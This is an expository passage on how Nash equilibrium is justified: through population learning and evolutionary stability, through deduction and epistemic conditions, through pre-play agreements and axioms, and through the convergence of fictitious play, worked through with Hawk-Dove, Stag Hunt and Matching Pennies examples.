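Suppose first that people sometimes try actions that nobody is using. Weibull calls adaptation innovative if, whenever some action would earn more than the average in its population, the share using at least one such action grows, even if it starts at zero. Every stationary state is then an equilibrium. In a state that is not an equilibrium, some people use an action that is not a best response, so the average payoff in their population is below what a best response would earn. The share using at least one better-than-average action must then be growing, so the state is not stationary. This holds even if people do not find the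 best action or know anyone else's payoffs. Weibull extends the result to populations with a memory of earlier payoffs.

Now suppose that people only imitate. If $x_a$ is the share of a population that uses action $a$, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_a}{dt} = x_a\, g_a(x),$$

where the growth rate $g_a$ depends on the whole population state $x$. An action with a share of zero stays at zero. The best-known example is the replicator dynamic from evolutionary biology, in which $g_a$ is the payoff to $a$ minus the average payoff in the population.

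When players learn by imitation, a stationary state need not be an equilibrium. Mailath imagines a market where each pair of traders can share a gain of 4. Two cautious traders get 2 each. A bold trader who meets a cautious one gets 3 and leaves 1, but two bold traders fail to agree and get nothing. Everyone being cautious is not an equilibrium, because any one trader could earn 3 instead of 2 by being bold. But there is no bold trader to copy, so the traders can all remain cautious indefinitely.

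Such a state is fragile. If a few bold traders arrive from another town, they earn more than the locals, who start to copy them. Weibull's results for imitation rule out such cases. He assumes that whenever some actions earn more than the average, the share of people using at least one of them grows. A stationary state is then an equilibrium if every action is in use, or if the state is dynamically stable, meaning that a small disturbance, such as the arrival of a few people who use a missing action, does not lead the population far away. If a population starts with every action in use and its shares converge, the limit is an equilibrium.

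### Mixed equilibrium as population shares

On the mass-action interpretation, the equilibrium probabilities are population shares, so there is also no need to explain why indifferent players would choose exactly those probabilities. Each person may use a single action all the time.

In Hawk–Dove, two Doves get 3 each, two Hawks get 0 each, and when a Dove meets a Hawk, the Dove gets 1 and the Hawk 4. In a single population of animals that meet at random, the symmetric equilibrium can consist of equal numbers of animals that always play Hawk and animals that always play Dove. If 60% are Hawks, Doves average 1.8 and Hawks 1.6, so Doves become more common. If 40% are Hawks, Hawks average 2.4 and Doves 2.2, so Hawks become more common. Mailath's traders face the same payoff differences, so their market also settles at half bold and half cautious.

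If a share $h$ of the animals are Hawks, a Hawk earns $1 - 2h$ more than a Dove on average, so under the replicator dynamic $h$ changes at the rate $h(1-h)(1-2h)$. This rate is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1, but only 1/2 is an equilibrium. The other two values are stationary because no animal uses one of the actions. The animals do worse at this equilibrium than if they were all Doves, when they would average 3, but a single Hawk among those Doves would get 4.

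Variation across a species may be a mixed equilibrium of this kind. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) note in *A course in game theory* that biologists have used the theory to explain the distribution of tongue lengths in bees and tube lengths in flowers.

### One population or two

The even split is stable only if the animals cannot tell which role they are in. Suppose instead that every contest is between the owner of a territory and a visitor, and that owners and visitors are separate populations. Let $p$ be the share of owners who play Hawk and $q$ the share of visitors who do. Each population now responds only to the other:

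$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(1-2q), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)(1-2p).$$

The state with both shares at one half is still stationary, but it is no longer stable. If slightly more than half of the visitors become Hawks, owners do better as Doves, so the share of Hawks among owners falls below one half. This makes Hawk more attractive to visitors, and the share of Hawks among them rises further, until all the visitors are Hawks and all the owners are Doves. If the share of Hawks had first risen among owners instead, the roles would have been reversed. A single population does not split this way because extra Hawks meet one another and do badly, whereas visitors never meet other visitors.

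These outcomes are the two pure equilibria of the game, which Osborne and Rubinstein describe as different conventions about who yields. Each pair gets a total of 5, compared with an average of 4 under the even split. Only the player in the aggressive role gains, because the player who yields gets 1, less than the average of 2 under the even split.

Which equilibria can serve as steady states therefore depends on what people can observe. If Mailath's traders meet on neutral ground, they settle at half bold and half cautious. If they meet at one trader's shop and can condition their behaviour on whose shop it is, they settle on a rule about who gives way.

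Nash's mass-action argument assumes a separate population for each role. Mailath cites a result by Klaus Ritzberger and Weibull that, under the replicator dynamic with separate populations, an equilibrium is asymptotically stable if and only if it is strict. Asymptotic stability means that the population stays near the equilibrium and returns to it after any small disturbance. Mixed equilibria are never strict, so none is asymptotically stable. The mass-action argument shows that if the shares of players using each strategy are stable, they must form an equilibrium, but it does not show that the shares in a mixed equilibrium would be stable.

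### Evolutionary stability

Biologists have a test for stability that does not require a full model of how shares change. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 for a single population playing a symmetric game. Suppose nearly everyone uses a strategy $\sigma$ and a few invaders use another strategy $\tau$. Write $u(\sigma, \tau)$ for the payoff to $\sigma$ against $\tau$. The strategy $\sigma$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every different $\tau$, either

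$$u(\sigma,\sigma) > u(\tau,\sigma),$$

or

$$u(\sigma,\sigma) = u(\tau,\sigma) \quad \text{and} \quad u(\sigma,\tau) > u(\tau,\tau).$$

Either way, $\sigma$ is a best response to itself, so a population that uses it is in a symmetric equilibrium. In the second case, invaders do as well as everyone else against the established population, so they die out only if they do worse against one another than the established players do against them.

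In Hawk–Dove, let $\sigma$ be the equal mixture and let an invader play Hawk with probability $h$. Every strategy earns 2 against $\sigma$, so stability depends on payoffs against the invader's strategy. Against that strategy, $\sigma$ earns $3.5 - 3h$ and the invader's strategy earns $3 - h - 2h^2$. The difference is $2(h - \tfrac12)^2$, which is positive unless $h = \tfrac12$, so the equal mixture is evolutionarily stable.

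The mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt fails the test. In this equilibrium, each hunter chooses Stag with probability 3/4. Hunters who always choose Stag earn 3 against this population, the same as everyone else. But they earn 4 against one another, while the established strategy earns 3.75 against them, so they can spread.

An evolutionarily stable strategy is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic, but the converse is false. Reinhard Selten showed in 1980 that when individuals can condition their behaviour on their role, only strict equilibria are evolutionarily stable. In a non-strict equilibrium, some role has another best response. Invaders can play it in that role and behave like everyone else in the other role. Their opponents then always behave in the usual way, so the invaders do exactly as well as everyone else and selection does not remove them.

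In biology, payoffs are expected numbers of offspring, and natural selection takes the place of learning. But when two genes jointly determine a trait, recombination can break up successful combinations, and average fitness can fall. This had led some population geneticists to reject fitness maximization as the main principle of evolution. Peter Hammerstein and Selten addressed the problem with an analogy, which Kuhn and colleagues include in their account. A population may stay unchanged until a new mutation arrives, just as a streetcar may wait at several stops while passengers get on and off. Hammerstein and Selten proved, for a standard model with two genes, that only a Nash equilibrium can be the terminal stop, where no further mutation changes the population's behaviour.

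### Finite populations

In a finite population, the shares of actions among a player's possible opponents do not exactly match those in the whole population, because nobody plays against themselves. Bernergård and Wärneryd (2011), in *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability*, show that this difference alone can eliminate a mixed equilibrium.

Suppose ten people meet in random pairs, and both members of a pair get 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. An even split between left and right would be an equilibrium in an infinite population. But with ten people, each person on the left can meet four others on the left and five on the right, so switching would raise their probability of matching from 4/9 to 5/9. With $n$ people the gain from switching is $1/(n-1)$, which is always positive, so the even split is not an equilibrium in any finite population.

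An even split does survive among ten animals playing Hawk–Dove. Each Hawk is equally likely to meet any of the other nine animals, four Hawks and five Doves. It earns 20/9 on average, compared with 19/9 if it became a Dove. A Dove earns 17/9, compared with 16/9 if it became a Hawk. The small distortion now makes every animal strictly better off staying as it is. For symmetric games with two actions, Bernergård and Wärneryd prove that a mixed equilibrium survives in this way exactly when it is neutrally stable, meaning that a small group of invaders cannot do better than everyone else.

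With three actions, the correspondence fails. If equal numbers play rock, paper and scissors, someone who plays rock meets rock slightly less often than paper or scissors, and so would gain slightly by switching to scissors. The even split is therefore not an exact equilibrium, although it is neutrally stable in the version of the game that they study. But the gain from switching becomes negligible in a large population, so the split is an example of the approximate equilibrium that Nash had in mind.

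This problem does not arise if each role has its own population. Barlo and Carmona (2011), in *Strategic Behavior in Non-Atomic Games*, observe that with any finite number of people in each role, a pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if and only if the average behaviour in each role is an equilibrium of the original game. With infinitely many people in their model, nobody can affect the average, so every action is equally good for everyone and every pattern is an equilibrium. They avoid this by letting each person believe that their choice has a small effect, and then making that effect shrink towards zero.

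Chance also disturbs the shares in a finite population. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, compare populations of $N$ people per role with the smooth equations that describe infinite ones. Over any fixed period, the probability that a population deviates from the equations' solution by more than a given amount falls exponentially as $N$ grows. The time a population stays near a state that attracts nearby states grows at least exponentially with $N$, so a large population can look settled for a very long time and still leave eventually.

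### Harsanyi's purification

Mixing in a population means that different people choose different actions. Harsanyi proposed in 1973 that the same person may choose different actions on different occasions, because payoffs fluctuate slightly for reasons that others cannot see.

Take Bach or Stravinsky, and suppose that each person's payoff from hearing their favourite composer with the other is not exactly 2 but 2 plus a private bonus. The bonus depends on the person's mood and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.1. People go to their favourite concert if the bonus is above some cutoff $c$, which happens with probability $\pi = 1 - c/0.1$. A person whose bonus is exactly $c$ must be indifferent. The favourite concert gives this person $(1 - \pi)(2 + c)$, because the other person comes along with probability $1 - \pi$, and the other concert gives $\pi$. Setting these equal gives

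$$c^2 + 3c - 0.1 = 0,$$

so $c$ is about 0.033 and $\pi$ is about 0.670. As the range of the bonus shrinks to zero, $\pi$ approaches 2/3, the probability in the mixed equilibrium of the original game.

Everyone in this example whose bonus is not exactly at the cutoff strictly prefers one concert, and nobody tosses a coin. An observer who cannot see their moods would still think they were randomizing. Harsanyi showed that almost all mixed equilibria can be approximated in this way.

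The two accounts imply different observable behavior. If Hawks and Doves are different animals, each animal behaves the same way every time, whereas under purification each animal's choices vary with its circumstances. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, allow for another possibility, a steady state in which the probabilities describe what players believe about their opponents.

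Purification explains why an individual would play their part in a mixed equilibrium, but not why a population would stay near it. If people in player 2's role go to Stravinsky slightly more often than the equilibrium requires, more people in player 1's role will prefer Stravinsky too, and both populations will move towards the pure equilibrium in which everyone goes to Stravinsky.

### Events that happen only once

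Many situations that economists and political scientists model as games happen only once. A government's first auction of radio licences, for example, has no population of experienced players to draw from, and the same is true of a nuclear crisis. Osborne replies that inexperienced players may be able to draw on similar situations or other sources of information, and that whether Nash equilibrium fits is "a matter of judgment".

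This reply holds only to the extent that the new situation resembles the old one. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a dollar and another can accept or get nothing. Mailath reports that people in experiments reject offers as high as 30 cents. One explanation he considers is that final offers are rare in ordinary life, where turning down a poor offer often leads to a better one. People would then be applying experience from a different game until they learned that this one had no second round. Experience from other games can thus lead players away from the predicted outcome, and an analyst who relies on it should say where it comes from.

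### Repeated dealings with the same partner

The assumption that people treat each play in isolation fails when they expect to meet again. Suppose two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a 90% chance after each play that they will play again. Each stays quiet until the other finks, and then always finks. Someone who stays quiet expects a total of $2/0.1 = 20$. Someone who finks gets 3 at once and 1 in each later play, for an expected total of $3 + 0.9/0.1 = 12$. Mutual silence can therefore last among experienced people, although it is not an equilibrium of the game in the table.

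The usual response, which Osborne and Rubinstein adopt, is to model the whole relationship as one repeated game. An action in the larger game is a plan for all the meetings, and the steady-state interpretation applies to a population of people who enter many such relationships. The pattern of mutual silence is an equilibrium of this game. But people now have more to learn from experience. Those who always stay quiet with partners who do the same never see what happens after someone finks, which they need to know to judge whether their plan is best.

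Even when players change partners, they may still influence others' future behaviour. Mailath notes that models of imitation assume that people ignore this influence. The assumption is reasonable in a city, but in a village with ten traders, everyone would notice if one trader changed habits, and that trader would know it.

### Rubinstein's criticisms

Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that game theorists' use of "strategy" does not match the word's usual meaning, a plan of action. In a game with several moves, a complete strategy covers even situations that the player's own earlier moves rule out. For example, someone who intends to stay out of a market must still specify what they would do after entering it, although they don't need this instruction to carry out their plan. In Rubinstein's view, an equilibrium strategy describes the plan together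 with the considerations that make it optimal.

Experience shows what people do but not what they would have done in situations that did not arise, which is a difficulty for the steady-state interpretation. One reply is that people make mistakes and experiment, so even unusual situations come up occasionally. This reply works when such situations are common enough to learn from. It is unnecessary when each player makes only a single choice, as in Hawk–Dove or Matching Pennies.

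Rubinstein also maintains that a good model should describe a situation as the participants perceive it. This seems to conflict with the mass-action interpretation, in which participants need not know that they are playing a game. A defender can answer that they only have to compare the results of their actions, whatever they think produces those results. But the criticism is valid for the choice of which actions to include in the model. If no trader has ever thought of bargaining boldly, the all-cautious market is an equilibrium of the game that contains only the actions the traders consider, which is the game whose steady states their experience can support. It is not an equilibrium of the game that an economist would write down, which would include bold bargaining.

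His broadest objection is that game theory investigates the concepts people use in reasoning about conflict and does not try to predict behaviour. But the textbook he wrote with Osborne presents the steady-state interpretation as a way of explaining regularities, as other sciences do. The two aims are compatible if the prediction is conditional. The theory implies that if a pattern persists among people who know the results of the alternatives, no one should be able to gain by being the only person to deviate from it. An observer who can measure those results can check this prediction, and the theory need not forecast which pattern a population will adopt.

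## What players could deduce without experience

Nash's thesis also contains an argument for equilibrium in a game that people play only once. It assumes that the players are rational and know the whole game, including one another's payoffs. According to Nash, a "rational" prediction of their behaviour should be unique, the players should be able to deduce and use it, and knowing it should not lead any of them to depart from it. Any such prediction is an equilibrium, because if player 1 had a better reply to player 2's predicted action, knowing the prediction would lead player 1 to choose that reply instead.

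The argument shows what a unique rational prediction would be, but not that one exists. In 1982 the economist Leif Johansen explicitly assumed something similar, that if a decision is rational for one player, the other can correctly predict it. This view assumes that players' beliefs are correct, whereas the steady-state interpretation attributes correct beliefs to experience.

### Several equilibria

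In a seminar published by Kuhn and colleagues, Eric van Damme pointed out that Nash's argument fails when a game has several equilibria. Even if two people playing Bach or Stravinsky are sure that rational players choose an equilibrium, they don't know which one, and if they guess differently they end up at different concerts.

The payoffs alone give no reason to favour either composer, so one might try to single out one equilibrium by requiring symmetry. Only the mixed equilibrium is symmetric, and it is worse for both players than either pure one. In the Stag Hunt all three equilibria are symmetric, so the requirement rules none of them out.

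*Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games* (Hu and Kaneko, 2026) turns the deductive view into a rule for two players. Each chooses an action that is best against every action the other might choose under the same rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule selects Fink for both. In Bach or Stravinsky, the rule is satisfied if Bach is the only possible choice for both players or if Stravinsky is, but not if both concerts are possible, because Bach is not the best reply to Stravinsky. The players therefore cannot deduce which concert to choose unless something outside the game, such as a social norm, singles one out.

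Hu and Kaneko regard this as the limit of what people can deduce, not a defect of the theory. They consider only pure strategies, and if no payoffs tie, their rule gives a definite answer only in games with exactly one pure equilibrium.

### Rationalizability

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently asked what players can deduce from common knowledge of their rationality alone, without assuming that anyone's prediction is correct. Rationality is common knowledge when everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

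A rational player never chooses an action that is not a best response to any belief about the others. Players who know that the others are rational can therefore delete the others' actions of this kind. In the smaller game that remains, further actions may no longer be best responses to anything, so the players can delete those too. Formally, let $R_i^0$ be all of player $i$'s actions, and for each $k \ge 1$ let

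$$R_i^k = \{a_i : a_i \text{ is a best response to some belief over } R_{-i}^{k-1}\},$$

where a belief is a probability distribution over the others' remaining actions. The actions that survive every round are rationalizable.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one round of deleting strictly dominated actions leaves only Fink, so neither suspect needs to know that the other is rational. In Bach or Stravinsky, this procedure deletes nothing, because each concert is the best response to the other player choosing the same one. Player 1 can go to Bach expecting player 2 to do the same, while player 2 goes to Stravinsky expecting player 1 there. Each can justify that expectation by attributing a matching expectation to the other, and so on at every level. The players can therefore end up at different concerts without either having made a mistake in reasoning.

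Deduction is most successful in the Cournot duopoly with costs of 30 per unit. A firm that expects its rival to produce $y$ on average does best to produce $(90 - y)/2$, so neither firm produces more than 45. A firm that knows this about its rival produces at least 22.5. One more step lowers the maximum to 33.75, and the next raises the minimum to 28.125. Each step halves the range of possible outputs around the equilibrium output of 30. After ten steps the range is less than 0.1 wide, though the tenth step relies on nine layers of knowledge about rationality.

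With a third firm that has the same costs, deduction stops after one step. No firm produces more than 45, but a firm's two rivals might together produce anything from 0 to 90, and every output from 0 to 45 is a best response to some total in that range. This game has only one equilibrium, in which each firm produces 22.5. Firms can calculate it if they accept Nash's premise of a unique rational prediction, but not if they know only that everyone is rational. Players therefore cannot always deduce an equilibrium from rationality alone, even when it is the only one.

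Hu and Kaneko object that rationalizability lets players pick any surviving prediction arbitrarily and assume that the others do the same. This is a fair objection to rationalizability as advice on how to decide, but it does not affect the negative result that common knowledge of rationality leaves these choices open.

### What players would have to know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Aumann and Brandenburger worked out what further knowledge would lead to equilibrium. In their framework, a rational player maximizes expected payoff given their beliefs, and a player knows something if they give it probability 1. They first observe that if all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will do, their actions form an equilibrium, even if nobody knows anyone else's payoffs or whether anyone else is rational. Experienced people in a pure steady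 state meet these conditions.

People who play a game once seldom know what the others will do, so the main theorems concern conjectures, which are players' probability distributions over the others' actions. Suppose there are two players, and each knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture. Then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, with player 2's conjecture about player 1 serving as player 1's mixed strategy, and vice versa.

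If player 2 thinks player 1 might choose an action, that action must be a best response to player 1's conjecture, because player 2 knows player 1's payoffs and conjecture and knows that player 1 is rational. The same holds with the roles reversed. Every action with positive probability is therefore a best response, which is Nash's condition for an equilibrium.

Knowing each other's conjectures makes the players' beliefs consistent. In Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 can be certain that player 2 will choose Bach while player 2 is certain that player 1 will choose Stravinsky, even if their rationality is common knowledge. But if player 1 knew what player 2 expected, player 1 would infer that player 2 would choose Stravinsky and would abandon the original belief. Even players who know each other's conjectures may choose different concerts, since those conjectures may be those of the mixed equilibrium.

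With three or more players, two of them might disagree about what a third will do. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore make two stronger assumptions. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge. Payoffs and rationality need not be common knowledge, as long as everyone knows them.

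If the players have a common prior and their conjectures are common knowledge, any two players have the same belief about a third. This is because common knowledge lets us restrict the prior to the situations in which the players hold those conjectures, so all the conjectures come from a single probability distribution. A player's conjecture is also the same whichever action that player has chosen, so the players' actions are independent under this distribution, as they are in a profile of mixed strategies.

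Without a common prior, the players' beliefs may not form an equilibrium. Suppose players 1 and 2 play Matching Pennies, and player 3 can either take 2 for certain or accept a bet that pays 3 if the pennies match and 0 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, the pennies match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and player 3 refuses it. But if player 3 believes that each penny shows Head half the time and that the two match with probability 3/4, the bet is worth 2.25 and player 3 accepts it. The conjectures and everyone's rationality can still be common knowledge, and everyone has the same belief about each player taken separately. The beliefs do not form an equilibrium because player 3 expects a correlation that players 1 and 2 do not.

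Common knowledge of the conjectures also matters. Aumann and Brandenburger describe games in which the players have a common prior and know one another's conjectures, know that they know them, and so on to any chosen finite depth, yet the conjectures are not an equilibrium. Barelli (2009), Hellman (2013), and Bach and Tsakas (2014) later obtained the equilibrium conclusion with weaker common-knowledge conditions, as Brandl and Brandt (2023) note in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*. Bach and Tsakas, for instance, impose conditions only on certain pairs of players.

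Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of how a player might know what a stranger believes. A car buyer has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and knows that the salesman has them, so the buyer knows the salesman's conjecture. They warn against making too much of this story, but the buyer's knowledge comes from a record of earlier sales. The theorem's most demanding condition, knowledge of the other player's conjecture, therefore holds here because of experience, which deduction was supposed to replace.

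### Agreements made before play

Players who cannot deduce an equilibrium might agree on one. If they can talk before a game but cannot make binding contracts, an agreement will hold only if each of them has a reason to keep it. The two suspects' promise to stay quiet would not hold, because each gains by breaking it if the other keeps it. No player gains by breaking an agreement to play an equilibrium if the others keep it, which is why many game theorists have described equilibria as self-enforcing agreements.

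Robert Aumann disputed this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using a version of the Stag Hunt in which a player who hunts hares does better if the other player hunts the stag.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are equilibria, and the hunters agree to hunt the stag. Player 1 wants player 2 to keep the promise whatever player 1 intends to do, because player 2's cooperation raises player 1's payoff from 0 to 9 if player 1 hunts the stag and from 7 to 8 if player 1 hunts hares. A hunter who plans to break the agreement therefore also benefits from making it, so the promise carries no information. Stag is the better choice only for a hunter who is at least 7/8 sure that the other will hunt the stag, and the conversation gives a less confident hunter no reason to become more confident.

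Promises are more informative in Bach or Stravinsky. A player who is going to Stravinsky would lose by persuading the other player to go to Bach, so saying "I am going to Bach" is worthwhile only if it is true.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin replied in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that promises might still work in Aumann's game. They called a promise self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. A promise to hunt the stag is not self-signalling, but it is self-committing, since a hunter whose partner believes the promise gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. Farrell and Rabin expected that being self-committing would often be enough for a promise to work.

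Aumann's objection is strongest if player 1 chose Hare before speaking and is only trying to influence player 2. If player 1 is still undecided, the conversation can change player 1's own plans, because player 1 now has some reason to think that player 2 will choose Stag. Even so, player 1 must think it likely enough that player 2 believes the promise, and the payoffs do not determine whether player 1 will think so. An agreement that is an equilibrium gives no one a reason to break it if the others keep it, but it still holds only among people who already trust each other enough.

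### Axioms for equilibrium

A different kind of argument starts with a rule that assigns a set of solutions to every game, and asks which rules treat related games consistently. Crescenzi (2026), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, proves that the rule "select all Nash equilibria" is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- If every player has an action that is at least as good as any other whatever the others do, the profile of those actions is a solution.
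- Deleting strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some other action whatever the others do, does not change the set of solutions.
- A solution remains a solution if we delete actions that are not part of it.
- If a profile is a solution of two smaller games, it is also a solution of the game formed by merging them, in which each player has all their actions from both.

For the proof, suppose a rule selected (Stag, Hare) in the original Stag Hunt, where a hare is worth 3. If player 2's Stag is deleted, (Stag, Hare) is still a solution by the third axiom. Player 1 now gets 0 from Stag and 3 from Hare, so Stag is strictly dominated, and by the second axiom deleting it leaves the solutions unchanged. But (Stag, Hare) no longer exists after that deletion, a contradiction. The same steps rule out any profile from which some player could gain by deviating.

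The other two axioms ensure that the rule selects every equilibrium, including (Hare, Hare) in the Stag Hunt. If we fix player 2's action at Hare, then Hare is best for player 1 and player 2 has no alternative, so the first axiom makes (Hare, Hare) a solution of this smaller game. The same is true if we fix player 1's action instead. Merging the two smaller games gives the full Stag Hunt, so by the fourth axiom (Hare, Hare) is a solution there too.

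The merger, however, adds the profile (Stag, Stag), which was in neither of the small games and which both hunters prefer. The fourth axiom still requires the rule to keep (Hare, Hare). Anyone who thinks that rational hunters would move together to (Stag, Stag) has a reason to reject the axiom. Crescenzi notes that the axiom fails for strong Nash equilibrium, which also rules out profitable joint deviations.

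Brandl and Brandt compare games that differ in their payoffs instead of their actions. They consider rules that select at least one profile of mixed strategies in every game, and prove that only Nash equilibrium satisfies three axioms. The first requires a player to give positive probability to an action that is strictly better than all their others, whatever anyone else does. The second lets players divide probability in any way between duplicates of an action, and requires that removing a duplicate change nothing else. The third requires that a profile that is a solution of two games also be a solution when a coin toss decides which game's payoffs apply after the players have chosen.

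Rationalizability violates the coin-toss axiom. Suppose player 2 is indifferent between Left and Right, and player 1 has these payoffs:

| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Player 1 can justify Bottom in game 1 by expecting Left, and in game 2 by expecting Right. If a fair coin decides between the games, Top yields 2 on average and Bottom yields 1, whatever player 2 does. Bottom is therefore rationalizable in each game but not in their average. This cannot happen with a strategy profile that is an equilibrium of both games, because the profile specifies player 2's strategy and player 1 must respond to that same strategy in each game.

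Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, assume that people can treat unrelated games separately. If one profile is a solution of one game and another profile is a solution of a second game, playing the two independently must be a solution when people play both games at once and add up the payoffs. They also require that players never choose an action less often than one with a lower expected payoff, and never choose strictly dominated actions. Under these requirements, every solution is a Nash equilibrium.

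Suppose a player sometimes uses an action that earns 0.1 less than another, and now faces eleven copies of this game together with a simple choice between 1 and 0. The player would sometimes make the mistake in all eleven copies and take the 1, but would never avoid every mistake and take the 0, even though that would earn 0.1 more in total. If dominated actions are allowed and all players are treated alike, the only other possibility is logit quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more.

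The three sets of axioms support slightly different conclusions. Those of Crescenzi and of Brandl and Brandt require a rule to select every equilibrium, whereas those of Sandomirskiy and colleagues allow it to leave some out. Brandl and Brandt's result also depends on players choosing independently. Two concertgoers who can see the same coin toss could go to Bach after heads and to Stravinsky after tails. Each would have an expected payoff of 1.5, and neither would gain by ignoring the coin. This is a correlated equilibrium. Brandl (2026) points out in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* that correlated equilibrium also satisfies the three axioms once such devices are possible.

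None of these results gives a player a reason to expect the others to play an equilibrium. Crescenzi describes the axioms as principles for an impartial selector who chooses among whole profiles. Such a selector judges each player's action against what the others do in the same profile, so beliefs match behaviour from the start. The axioms show theorists what they commit to by using Nash equilibrium, which helps them choose between it and other solution concepts. But a concertgoer who accepts all of Crescenzi's axioms learns only that (Bach, Bach) and (Stravinsky, Stravinsky) are both solutions, and must still guess which concert the other person will attend.

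## Whether learning and adaptation lead to equilibrium

The equilibrium condition identifies the profiles that no single player has a reason to leave, but does not describe how players reach them. Weibull's results on populations also apply only where behaviour converges. Whether it converges depends on how people adjust, and nobody has found a plausible rule of adjustment that leads to equilibrium in every game.

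### Fictitious play

In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play as a way to compute solutions of zero-sum games. Each player counts how often the opponent has used each action so far, treats these frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and chooses a best response to it.

Suppose both players start with Head in Matching Pennies, and an indifferent player repeats their last action. In round 2, each player has seen the other play only Head, so player 1 plays Head to match it and player 2 plays Tail to differ.

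| Rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's Heads so far | Player 2's Heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head | Head | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2–3 | Head | Tail | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4–7 | Tail | Tail | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 8–13 | Tail | Head | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| 14–21 | Head | Head | 11 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| 22–31 | Head | Tail | 21 of 31 | 15 of 31 |

From round 2 on, each run is two rounds longer than the one before. The history grows much faster than the runs, so each run affects the overall frequencies less and less. After 9,901 rounds, each player's share of Head is within about one percentage point of one half, the equilibrium probability.

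Brown conjectured that this happens in all two-person zero-sum games, and Julia Robinson proved it the same year. To see why, let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the players' frequencies so far and $u$ player 1's payoff, and define

$$V = \max_a u(a, \bar y) - \min_b u(\bar x, b).$$

$V$ is the highest payoff player 1 could expect against $\bar y$, minus the lowest payoff player 2 could hold player 1 to against $\bar x$. It is zero if the frequencies form an equilibrium and positive otherwise. After $t$ rounds, one more round moves each player's frequencies about $1/t$ of the way towards their current best response. If the best responses are $a$ and $b$, the first term of $V$ changes by $[u(a,b) - u(a,\bar y)]/t$ and the second by $[u(a,b) - u(\bar x,b)]/t$. Subtracting cancels $u(a,b)$, so $V$ changes by $-V/t$ and shrinks towards zero. This calculation ignores the rounds in which a best response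 changes, which make the full proof harder and convergence slower. In some zero-sum games, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of actions.

Outside zero-sum games, the two terms involve different players' payoffs, so they do not cancel. Fictitious play still converges in potential games, as Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996, and in two-player games without ties in which one player has only two actions.

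### Shapley's cycle

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a two-player game in which fictitious play does not converge. Each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 wants to choose the same number as player 2, while player 2 wants to choose the number after player 1's, with 1 coming after 3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

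In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability one third. If both start with 1, fictitious play goes through (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 1), then returns to (1, 1), repeating each pair for a run of rounds before moving to the next. With the same rule for ties as before, the first eight runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. Each run eventually becomes about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so by the time it ends it makes up about a third of all rounds played. The share of rounds in which player 1 has chosen a given number keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

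The cycle is also stable, as Berger notes, so small disturbances do not end it. In the cycle, the players together earn 1 in every round, compared with an average of 2/3 at the equilibrium, because they never reach the three cells in which both get 0.

### Average frequencies and actual play

Even when the frequencies converge, players may never behave as the equilibrium describes. In Matching Pennies, the run that ends in round 9,901 lasts 198 rounds, and player 1 loses a dollar in each. Player 1 doesn't notice the pattern because fictitious play counts actions and ignores their order.

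The problem is worse when players want to coordinate. Suppose two drivers meet every day, and on the first day one keeps left and the other keeps right. Each expects the other to do the same again, so both switch sides. Under fictitious play with the same rule for ties, they go on switching at the same times and clash every day. The share of days on which each driver keeps left approaches one half, as in the mixed equilibrium, but in that equilibrium they would clash only half the time.

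This failure depends on the order in which players update their beliefs. Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that in Brown's version of the rule, unlike the modern one, the players take turns, so the second driver sees the first keep left and does the same. Berger shows that this version has a very simple proof of convergence in a large class of games that includes potential games without ties. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) modifies the modern rule so that, in every game where the frequencies converge, the strategies players use from round to round converge too.

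Timing also matters for imitation. The replicator dynamic describes change in continuous time, but in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025) studied three discrete-time processes that it approximates. These processes can behave drastically differently from one another, ranging from convergence to chaos, even in symmetric games where each player has two actions.

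### Players who do not know one another's payoffs

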